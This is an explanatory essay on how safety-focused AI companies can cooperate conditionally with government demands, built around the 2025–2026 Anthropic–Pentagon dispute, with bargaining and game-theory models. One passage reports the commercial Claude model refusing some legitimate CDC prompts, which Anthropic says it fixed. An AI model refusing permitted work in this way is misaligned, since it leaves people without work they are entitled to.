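# Conditional cooperation: how safety-focused AI companies can answer government demands

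## What can a government demand of an AI company, and what answers are open to it?

Conditional cooperation means that an AI company agrees to work with a government within stated limits, and continues only while the government keeps to them. The idea matters most to safety-focused companies, meaning AI developers that give reducing the dangers of AI as a main reason they exist. Such a company may want governments as customers, partly for the revenue and partly in the hope that officials who use its systems will listen to its advice about them. It also has red lines, which are uses of its model that it says it will not permit at any price or under any pressure, and a government may eventually ask it to cross one.

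The product at issue is the frontier model. The US Congressional Research Service briefing *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) defines frontier models as the most advanced foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models trained on large datasets. Under California law, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Well-known American examples are Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's GPT models. The same model can draft a letter, look for weaknesses in a computer network or sort through intercepted messages, so a developer cannot tell from a sale how the customer will use it.

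### Where a company can limit the use of its model

A developer can set limits in four places, and the first is training. A model is stored as a very large file of numbers produced by training, and developers use part of that training to make the model decline certain requests. The model keeps those tendencies on any computer that runs the file, and changing them requires more training.

The developer can run a safety stack around the model, consisting of filters, monitoring, and classifiers, which are programs that sort requests into acceptable and harmful. A safety stack can stop a request as it arrives, and the developer can tighten or loosen it without changing the model. The developer can also set a usage policy, the contract terms that define what customers may and may not do. A usage policy can't stop misuse by itself, so it depends on the customer's honesty or on the developer discovering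 a breach and acting on it.

The last choice is where the model runs. A developer can watch the traffic, adjust the safety stack and cut a customer off if it serves the model from its own computers, but it may lose all three abilities if it delivers a copy to a customer's closed network.

Anthropic's work for the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), shows how much control an AI company can lose. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes the arrangement. Commercial customers get a version of Claude with limits trained into it, real-time safeguards that can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. National security customers get separate models called Claude Gov. A monitoring program records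 a risk score for each prompt to these models, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Anthropic also cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before approving. The court therefore called the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit".

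Technical limits can block uses that nobody meant to forbid. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic said it worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record contradicted that account. A contractual limit would not have blocked the prompts, but it also would not stop an agency determined to ignore it.

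### Terms, threats and orders

Government demands on an AI company differ in what happens if the company says no.

The mildest demand is a proposed contract term. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract it signs to buy AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the company. A company may decline the clause, as any seller may decline a buyer's terms, but it then loses the sale. The district court, which ruled against the Pentagon on most points, noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to choose another AI supplier.

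A threat attaches a penalty to refusal. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that unless the company accepted "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would have it designated a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply its model without the restrictions. This goes well beyond a customer's warning that it will buy elsewhere, because it uses public powers to strengthen one side of a negotiation. Such a threat can work even when its legal basis is doubtful. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) observed that Hegseth did not need to win in court so long as the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. He quoted James Baker, a former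 chief judge of the US military's appeals court, as saying that officials can sometimes get what they want just by having a power available.

A company is legally required to comply with a binding order whether or not it agrees. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, away from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter containing the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer.

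One demand can take all these forms in turn. The Pentagon first asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" as a contract term in the autumn of 2025. By late February it had added a threat to the request, and an order under the Defense Production Act would have made compliance compulsory.

Behind the demands stand four legal tools, which differ a good deal in reach:

- Ending a contract. An agency can stop buying, and federal contracts ordinarily reserve the right to terminate early for the government's convenience. The direct loss is the value of the contract. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, while the company put its annualised revenue above $30 billion in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.
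- Supply-chain risk designation. This is a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, including as a subcontractor to somebody else. Two statutes allow it: Section 3252, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the 2018 supply-chain act (FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. 4713), which gives a related power to the heads of executive agencies generally. Before Anthropic, no company had ever publicly received a designation under Section 3252, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, and the courts have since divided over the Pentagon's use of the two laws.
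- The Defense Production Act. This law of 1950 lets the president direct private firms to serve national defence needs, by making them accept defence orders ahead of other work or by allocating their services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, in the words of the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, tells businesses that they must accept such an order if they normally sell the item and can meet the delivery terms. The law needs periodic renewal, and the stopgap funding bill that Congress passed in September 2026 carries it only to December 11, as ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* (2026) reports.
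- Export controls. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad or releases it to foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, called the June order unprecedented, because the department had previously taken the view that using software remotely over the internet was not an export. The department lifted the controls about three weeks later, the German broadcaster DW reported.

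### Five possible answers

Suppose a defence ministry buys access to a model under a contract that bars it from using the model for mass surveillance of the country's own citizens. The ministry asks the company to replace that restriction with an "any lawful use" clause. The company has roughly five answers.

- It can accept in full. The sentence goes, and from then on only the law restrains the ministry. If the law happens to permit the bulk purchase of citizens' location records, the company has no contractual ground for objecting when the ministry feeds them to the model.
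- It can accept with limits. The company might agree that the ministry may analyse data about named suspects under a court warrant, drop various other restrictions that the ministry finds tiresome, and keep the ban on mass surveillance.
- It can comply under protest. The company does what the ministry wants, states that it considers the demand wrong or unlawful, and asks a court to reverse it.
- It can decline and help the customer switch. The sentence stays, and the company tells the ministry that it may prefer another supplier. Meanwhile it keeps the service running so that nobody's work collapses during the change.
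- It can refuse and resist. The company keeps the sentence and fights: it campaigns in public, sues over any penalty, perhaps withdraws its service at once. If the demand has become an order, resistance in its extreme form means disobeying it.

These answers run from most to least accommodating, though complying under protest fits the scale awkwardly because it gives the government everything it asked for immediately, while accepting with limits does not. The company withholds only its agreement and keeps the chance that a judge will later side with it.

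Which answers are realistic depends on the form of the demand. A company that is free to turn down a contract term has no need to comply with it under protest. If an order names the company, however, it cannot point the government to a competitor, and it can keep its limits only as far as the order, or an official with discretion over it, allows. Rozenshtein thought that a company facing a Defense Production Act order would most likely comply under protest and go to court at once, because the Act carries criminal penalties for disobedience. Anthropic's initial response to the June export controls was similar. It took the models offline while saying that it disagreed with the government's handling of the matter, as Newsday (2026) reported, but it was one of its customers that brought the lawsuit Mayer Brown describes.

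A threat does not formally rule out any of the five answers, but it changes their consequences. The company has to estimate how likely the government is to carry out the threat, how much damage that would do, and whether a court would intervene in time to prevent it.

Companies also combine these answers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one, but the company still sued when it was penalized. A company can accept that a customer is free to leave and still contest the customer's right to punish it.

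### Two meanings of conditional cooperation

"Accept with limits" is the answer closest to conditional cooperation, a term with two meanings that are easily confused. It can mean that the company says in advance what it will and will not do, and keeps to those limits however the government otherwise behaves. In game theory and experimental economics, it usually means that one party cooperates as long as its partner does, and stops or cuts back when the partner stops.

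A company can cooperate on terms without practicing reciprocity. For example, it could write strict limits into a contract and do nothing when the government broke them. It could also practice reciprocity without setting any limits on use, by cooperating only while the government paid on time, shared information about threats and left it alone. Anthropic's conduct in the spring of 2026 looks more like cooperation on terms. The Pentagon had blacklisted it in early March, yet in April, with its lawsuits pending, the company briefed senior officials on its new Mythos model and later gave government partners access to it.

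The definition at the start of this section combines the two meanings. The terms define what counts as a breach, and reciprocity means that the company continues only while the government keeps to the limits. Reciprocity is demanding because the company must be able to notice a breach, and a developer that cannot see its customer's prompts may never learn of one. The company must also be willing and able to stop, even though the customer may already have a working copy of the model.

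Conditional cooperation attracts safety-focused companies because full compliance and outright refusal both seem bad for them. If a company drops its red lines whenever a government asks, employees, customers and regulators have reason to discount its other safety promises. Anthropic argued that giving up its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". If a company refuses outright, the government can buy from somebody else, and the company may lose any say it had over how officials use AI. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. An offer with conditions is meant to keep both the company's promises and its relationship with the government. But the government has to accept the conditions, and officials may regard any limit beyond the law as a private firm's veto over decisions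 that belong to an elected government.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the main test of whether such an offer can work, because the company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. The Pentagon then threatened penalties and imposed them, and another department issued a binding order, all within about four months. The lawsuits put emails, memoranda and sworn statements from both sides into the court record, so outsiders can check much of what each party says about the other.

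## Why are complying and refusing both costly, and when would a conditional offer do better?

A company could lose credibility if it complies fully and influence if it refuses outright. The value of a conditional offer depends on how large these losses would be, though neither would appear on a balance sheet.

### How compliance damages credibility

Outsiders can read an AI developer's published safety policies, but they usually can't check whether it tests its models as thoroughly as it says or how well it guards the model files. Employees, customers and regulators therefore judge whether the company generally means what it says, and they apply that judgment to the promises they can't check. They learn a lot from a dispute with a government, because they can see that the company has to give something up to keep its promise.

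One concession can badly damage a company's credibility. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 60% chance that a company is sincere about safety. A sincere company would hold a red line under heavy pressure 95% of the time, and an insincere one 20% of the time. Out of 100 such companies, 3 of the 60 sincere ones would give way, as would 32 of the 40 insincere ones. An outsider who sees the company give way should put the chance that it is sincere at 3 in 35, or about 9%. If the company holds firm, the chance rises to about 88%. The drop to 9% makes all the company's promises less credible, including promises about testing or privacy that the government never asked it to break.

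In February 2026, Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* made much the same argument without the arithmetic. The article was advocacy, since it urged Google and OpenAI to back Anthropic instead of replacing it. It predicted that if safety commitments collapsed when a powerful customer objected, people would see them as marketing slogans and put less trust in what the companies later said about governing themselves. It also predicted that other powerful customers would learn that pressure works.

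Complying can make it harder for a safety-focused company to recruit. The newsletter Understanding AI reported during the same dispute that Anthropic's reputation as the most safety-focused laboratory had helped it hire leading researchers, and that Amodei was under internal pressure to stand firm. Customers may also wonder whether the company would honor the privacy terms in their own contracts if it faced a similar demand. Regulators have less reason to accept a voluntary promise in place of a rule, and a rival that was holding back because others did has less reason to continue.

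The commitments that the Biden White House negotiated with 16 AI companies in 2023 and 2024 provide some evidence of how such companies keep their promises in ordinary times. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting publicly on risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

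The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which had joined much later than the others, came last with 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores it describes work out at about 17%.)

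A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its word. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, and they mostly had not promised to publish proof. Other scores are too generous, because a company that made no audio or image models automatically passed the items on labelling AI-made audio and images. The study measures disclosure better than conduct. Still, outsiders could confirm only about half of the indicators for the average company from public documents, so they understandably give a lot of weight to the few tests they can watch.

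How much a concession damages credibility also depends on why the company made it. If a law compels compliance, nearly all companies will obey, sincere or not, so an outsider learns almost nothing from it and the estimate in the example stays near 60%. Accepting a contract term the company was free to decline does more damage.

Some companies have little to lose by complying. A developer that never advertised any red lines can sign an "any lawful use" clause without contradicting itself. xAI reportedly agreed in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Grok model in classified settings without restrictions. A Just Security article said this had hurt the company's credibility but offered no evidence that customers or staff had left. Many buyers choose a model on price and performance and will never hear about a clause in a defence contract. A company like Anthropic would probably lose credibility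 by complying, but nobody has measured that loss well enough to say that it always exceeds the value of the contract.

### How refusal costs influence

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* is the classic account of the choice between leaving and staying. People unhappy with a firm or an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and gives voice more time to work. Managers listen more carefully to people who might leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its most useful critics.

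Hirschman wrote mainly about customers and members, but much of his argument applies to a supplier. A company that has left government work can't object to a proposed use in a meeting, or explain to officials where its model is unreliable. The limits in its contract no longer apply. The government can also exit by buying elsewhere, and the easier that is, the less it has to listen to the company.

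Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology applied this reasoning to Anthropic in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use the company’s AI tech*. He said Meta, Google and xAI had been willing to let the Pentagon use their models for all lawful applications, so Anthropic had limited bargaining power and risked losing influence over how the Pentagon adopted AI.

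Refusal can also leave the public with less protection. Suppose a developer withdraws because a ministry wants to use its model for mass surveillance, and the ministry then buys a model from a less careful supplier that sets no restrictions. The surveillance goes ahead, and the ministry's other work now depends on that supplier too. The withdrawal helps only if the new model is worse at surveillance or arrives later, or if the refusal prompts legislators or other suppliers to act.

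But this argument can justify staying through almost anything. Hirschman discussed American officials who privately doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in government because they believed they could do more good there. The worse the policy became, the more important it seemed to stay. Their colleagues could tolerate the dissent because they knew the dissenters wouldn't resign. If an AI company accepts each new demand to preserve its influence, it risks the same outcome, with officials listening politely to its objections and carrying on.

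Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* turns Hirschman's account into a game between an organisation's leaders and its members. Exit is costly, and the leaders can prevent it by choosing a suitable policy. Voice, the members' capacity to take part in setting policy, is also costly, but it earns them a share of the surplus from avoiding exit. For an AI supplier, that surplus is what it and the government would lose if they parted. A government that could switch to an equally good model overnight at no cost would lose nothing, so it would have no reason to grant any conditions.

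### Making a refusal believable

Officials may doubt that a company would walk away from a large customer. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains how a negotiator can make such a threat believable by giving up some of his freedom to choose.

His example was a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller knows about the bet, she can accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has made a credible commitment, meaning a promise or threat that others believe because breaking it would leave its maker worse off than keeping it.

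An AI company can stake its reputation instead of money. Schelling pointed out that this works only in public, because an audience has to see both the opening position and the final result. He also thought commitments usually have to rest on a principle. A negotiator can't easily convince anyone that $2.07½ is his limit when $2.02¼ would do almost as well, but he can take a stand on a principle such as profit sharing. By that reasoning, a ban on mass domestic surveillance makes a more convincing red line than a limit on the number of searches per month.

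The credibility a company would lose by complying therefore also gives it bargaining power, because the more it would lose, the more reason officials have to believe it won't give in.

Commitments can also prevent a deal that both sides would have accepted. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post, each of whom signs a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives. The offers are incompatible, and neither person can change theirs to reach a price that suits both. Public statements can have the same effect. The day before the Pentagon's February 2026 deadline, its spokesman Sean Parnell wrote, "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms", as Understanding AI reported. Anthropic had already announced its red lines, so both sides would lose face by compromising.

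A company that retreats anyway also risks losing credibility. According to Schelling, a concession may mark the earlier commitment as "a fraud" and make the other side sceptical of the next one. A company can reduce this risk by deciding early which few restrictions are red lines. It can then trade away the others without breaking its word.

### A simple model of a conditional offer

The model below is illustrative, and its numbers are inventions that show how the pieces fit together. It starts with the state's decision, which depends on five quantities:

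- v is the value to the state of the company's model without conditions.
- c is the value of the uses that the conditions exclude.
- p is the cost of the precedent, such as other suppliers deciding that they can set conditions too.
- r is the value of the best rival model, which comes without conditions.
- s is the cost of switching to that rival.

The state accepts the conditions if

v − c − p ≥ r − s.

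The left side is what the state gets by accepting, and the right side is its outside option, or what it gets if negotiations fail. With v = 100, c = 2, p = 5, r = 90 and s = 4, accepting is worth 93 and switching is worth 86, so the state accepts. If the rival improves until r = 98, switching is worth 94 and the state leaves, even though the company still has the better model and hasn't changed its conditions.

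Rearranging the inequality gives c + p ≤ (v − r) + s, so the total cost of the conditions can't exceed the model's advantage over its rival plus the cost of switching. With the first set of numbers, the conditions cost 7 and the limit is 14, but the better rival lowers the limit to 6. This limit is Gehlbach's surplus seen from the state's side.

The Anthropic dispute roughly illustrates these quantities. Understanding AI noted that the Pentagon said it had no immediate plans to spy on Americans or build fully autonomous killer robots, so c looked small at the time. It could still have grown, and the Pentagon seemed to worry that Anthropic might interfere with a future operation. Parnell's statement suggests that p was large. Military and intelligence agencies used Claude heavily and would have had to rebuild internal systems to replace it, which raised s. But r was rising, since Grok had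 received clearance for classified work only days earlier, and a senior Pentagon official told reporters that the other companies were "close", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Narrowing the conditions reduces c but may not reduce p. With r = 90, a precedent cost above 14 would prevent a deal even if the conditions excluded nothing the state wanted to do. An official who believes that suppliers should never limit lawful government action may put p that high.

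The company has to choose before it knows what the state will do. Let K be the credibility it would lose by complying in full.

| Company's choice | What happens | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Make a conditional offer | The state accepts | 8 |
| Make a conditional offer | The state rejects it and punishes the company | −6 |
| Decline the business at the outset | The two sides part quietly | −3 |
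| Comply in full | The company keeps the business and loses credibility | 10 − K |

If q is the chance that the state accepts, the offer is worth 8q − 6(1 − q) on average, or 14q − 6.

If a company has a great deal of credibility at stake, so that K = 14, complying is worth −4, which is worse than declining at −3. The offer beats declining when 14q − 6 > −3, so the company should make it if the chance of acceptance is above 3/14, or about 21%. If K = 6, complying is worth 4, and the offer beats it only when 14q − 6 > 4, which requires a chance of acceptance above 5/7, or about 71%. If K is 2 or below, complying is worth at least as much as an accepted offer, so the company has no reason to take the risk. Two companies facing the same government can therefore reasonably make different choices, even if they agree about how it is likely to react.

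These thresholds assume that the state punishes a rejected offer without giving the company another chance to comply. In practice officials usually threaten first, which changes the result. A company with K = 14 would rather give in (−4) than be punished (−6), and a state that knows this has little reason to accept any conditions. The company can try Schelling's tactic of announcing its red line so publicly that K rises to 20. Complying is then worth −10, and officials can see that the threat won't work. If they carry it out anyway, backing down would hurt the company more than it would have before the announcement.

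A conditional offer also needs a better chance of acceptance when the penalty is larger. Suppose the company loses 20 instead of 6 when it is punished. The offer is then worth 28q − 20, and for the company with K = 14 the chance of acceptance, q, has to exceed 17/28, or about 61%. Other suppliers will notice a penalty of that size, so a government can discourage future conditional offers by punishing one company severely. It may do so even when accepting the conditions would have served it better in that case.

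A company can usually turn down a first government contract quietly, but once agencies depend on its model, officials may treat its withdrawal as hostile.

### What changes when the two sides meet again

A government and a major AI supplier expect to deal with each other repeatedly, so each has something to lose by cheating. Schelling observed that many agreements hold only because each party values the future bargains that trust makes possible more than what it would gain now by breaking its word.

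Game theorists usually study this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, say each year, the state either keeps to the agreed limits or breaks them, and the company either supports the state fully or holds back. If both cooperate, each gets R = 3. If one cheats while the other cooperates, the cheater gets T = 5 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, each gets P = 1. In a single round, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

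Now suppose both follow a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other side cheats, and then never cooperate again. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a player gives to next year compared with this year. Cooperating forever is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Cheating now earns 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

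Cooperation does at least as well as defection when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. The general threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), which here is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Elections and changes of officials weaken this mechanism because δ also includes the chance that the relationship lasts. An official who values next year at 90% of this year and has an 80% chance of keeping his post has a δ of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so he gains by keeping the agreement. If an approaching election cuts that chance to 50%, δ falls to 0.45 and he gains more by breaking it. The company can't punish him after he leaves. His successor may not feel bound by an informal understanding, and may resent being punished for somebody else's breach. A written contract remains in force after the official who signed it leaves, though a new administration can still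 try to renegotiate or end it.

Grim trigger also assumes that the company notices when the state cheats. If the company detects a breach with probability d each year, these payoffs give a threshold of δ ≥ 1/(1 + d). The threshold is still 0.5 if detection is certain, but it rises to about 0.91 if the chance of detection is 10%. It is hard to expect that much patience from officials who may leave within a year or two. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it may be unlikely to detect a breach of its usage policy unless somebody tells it.

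Schelling suggested breaking a large bargain into small ones. Two people who have each promised a million dollars to the Red Cross, provided the other gives too, can pay in small instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment. He also argued that a donor's threat to end all foreign aid over a small misuse of funds isn't believable, but a threat to make a small cut for each one is. An AI company could start with low-risk work and expand its service while the government kept to the terms, then respond to a minor breach by narrowing access. Narrowing access is difficult if the government already runs a copy of the model on its own network, where the company may be able to do little more than withhold the next version.

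### What experiments show about conditional cooperators

Grim trigger describes what a calculating player could do, but economists have also tested whether ordinary people cooperate conditionally when they have no future dealings to protect. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens, worth real money. A student could keep the tokens or put them into a shared project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token in it. If all four contributed everything, each would finish with 32 tokens, but a student who kept everything while the other three contributed everything would finish with 44.

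Each student first chose a single contribution, then filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A four-sided die decided which member's table would count. For the other three, the single contributions counted. Any entry could therefore affect earnings. The students knew they would play only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

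Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen, or about 30%, were free riders, who gave nothing however much the others gave. Another six, or 14%, roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly, and most gave somewhat less. Fischbacher and colleagues concluded that this selfish bias, together with the free riders, would make cooperation keep falling if such a group played repeatedly.

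Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined more than 7,000 individual observations from 17 replications and again found that conditional cooperators were the most common type and that free riding was frequent.

Researchers disagree about how many players understand the game. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) criticised a paper that put the share of confused players at only 2.5% to 4%. They pointed out that 74% of subjects in one of that paper's experiments answered a separate comprehension question wrongly, even after passing a quiz on the incentives. The usual pattern of rising contributions also appeared when people played a version of the game with computers. If confusion explains part of the pattern, fewer people choose to cooperate conditionally than the tables suggest.

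Even without that dispute, the experiment would be a poor guide to a state and its supplier. The students were equals with the same 20 tokens, and none could blacklist another or change the rules. Each row of the table showed them exactly what the others had given, while an AI company may not know what a customer is doing. They also paid into a common pool that benefited everyone equally, so they were more like rival AI companies deciding whether to keep the same restrictions than like a buyer and a seller. And a ministry doesn't have a person's sense of fairness, because many officials with different duties and incentives make its decisions. The downward spiral may still carry over. If both sides read every unclear term slightly in their own favour and respond to what they think the other has done, cooperation could decline without either openly breaking the agreement.

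### What a conditional offer needs to succeed

A conditional offer is most likely to succeed if it excludes only a few uses that the government can do without, which keeps c small. To keep p small as well, the company needs to give officials a way to accept without appearing to surrender. Schelling advised negotiators to help an opponent who is ready to concede by showing that the concession fits his earlier position. A company could, for example, base its condition on a rule that the government already says it follows. The company would also be wise not to celebrate the result as a victory.

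A conditional offer works only if the product stays hard to replace for as long as the company wants the conditions to last. The only supplier on a classified network has bargaining power, but that power shrinks as officials approve other models, unless rivals insist on the same conditions. That supplier does better to settle its terms early and in writing.

Both sides also need to know when somebody has broken the terms. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling compared the gradual erosion of a commitment to a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. A ministry under a ban on mass surveillance might analyse one suspect's messages, then those of his contacts, then those of everyone in his district, and no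 single step would clearly break the ban. In his earlier essay, Schelling recommended tying agreements to something observable, even if the dividing line is arbitrary. That fits awkwardly with his advice to base commitments on principles, but a good contract probably needs both a principle that the company can defend in public and a measurable limit that shows when someone has broken the terms.

Finally, concessions have to end the threat. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop someone from acting, from "compellence", which aims to make someone act. A compellent threat needs a deadline and an assurance that the pressure will stop once the other side complies. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline, but an assurance was harder to provide. The company was also at odds with the administration over chip exports and state AI laws, and President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks,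 had accused it of "fear-mongering" the previous October, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. If those disputes contributed to the threat, the pressure might have continued even if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's clause or offered a generous compromise.

The government also needs assurance that if it accepts two conditions, the company won't return with a third once officials depend on its model. Schelling thought such assurances were hard to demonstrate in advance, except through a long record of keeping one's word. Frontier AI companies and defence ministries have worked together for only a few years, so neither has much of a record to show the other.

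## What happened when Anthropic offered the Pentagon cooperation with two exceptions?

Anthropic was already working with the US government with the two exceptions it later tried to defend. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they accessed the Claude Gov models through other companies' platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed officials to analyse foreign intelligence, run offensive cyber operations and carry out some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

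The Pentagon expanded its relationship with Anthropic while both bans were in force. Its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, agreed to supply Claude Gov to all three branches.

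### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in one of its lawsuits over the dispute, the Pentagon first made this demand in September. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

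Amodei negotiated mainly with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Between December 4, 2025, and March 4, 2026, they argued about the bans by email and traded drafts of contract language. Amodei wrote that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI had made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could eventually remove his objection to autonomous warfare, but they would probably strengthen his objection to surveillance.

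Hegseth's "any lawful use" instruction of January 9 made a compromise harder. It appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Michael could no longer treat Anthropic's bans as merely the terms of one contract, because accepting them would have meant departing from a policy his superior had just announced.

On January 15 Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the guardrails he wanted. He said they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was "not second-guessing" how the Pentagon ran its operations. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael calling the guardrails "just not workable" and offering Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". He also rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. The article also reports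 that Michael's financial disclosures showed stock in xAI, a rival of Anthropic. This was a potential conflict of interest, although his position in the talks was also Hegseth's written policy.

The two men were still struggling with the wording on February 15, when Amodei wrote to Michael that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the exchange of legal language. The email appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026).

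Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and on February 12 he gave the New York Times an interview on the subject. Hegseth said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". A senior administration official said "everything's on the table", including ending the partnership, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*.

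### The ultimatum and the refusal

Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth on February 24. Heck later described the meeting in a sworn statement, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon's other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over it. He did not mention the models being unsafe or open to tampering.

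He ended by telling Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" by February 27 or face either a supply-chain risk designation or an order under the Defense Production Act. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official presented the two penalties as a package. Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. But they still worked as threats because both would harm Anthropic if it refused.

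The Pentagon sent new contract language overnight, before Anthropic gave its answer (Michigan Public, 2026). Anthropic said the text looked like a compromise but included "legalese" that would have let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*). Amodei told Michael that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

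Amodei refused publicly on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), where he kept the two bans narrow. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine, and said even fully autonomous ones, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, might be critical to national defence. He objected to building them on current models, which he considered too unreliable, and to using them before proper oversight existed. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make these systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

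On surveillance, Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work. He was concerned that a gap in American law lets the government buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record may reveal little, but a powerful model could combine millions of them to build a picture of the life of every person in the country.

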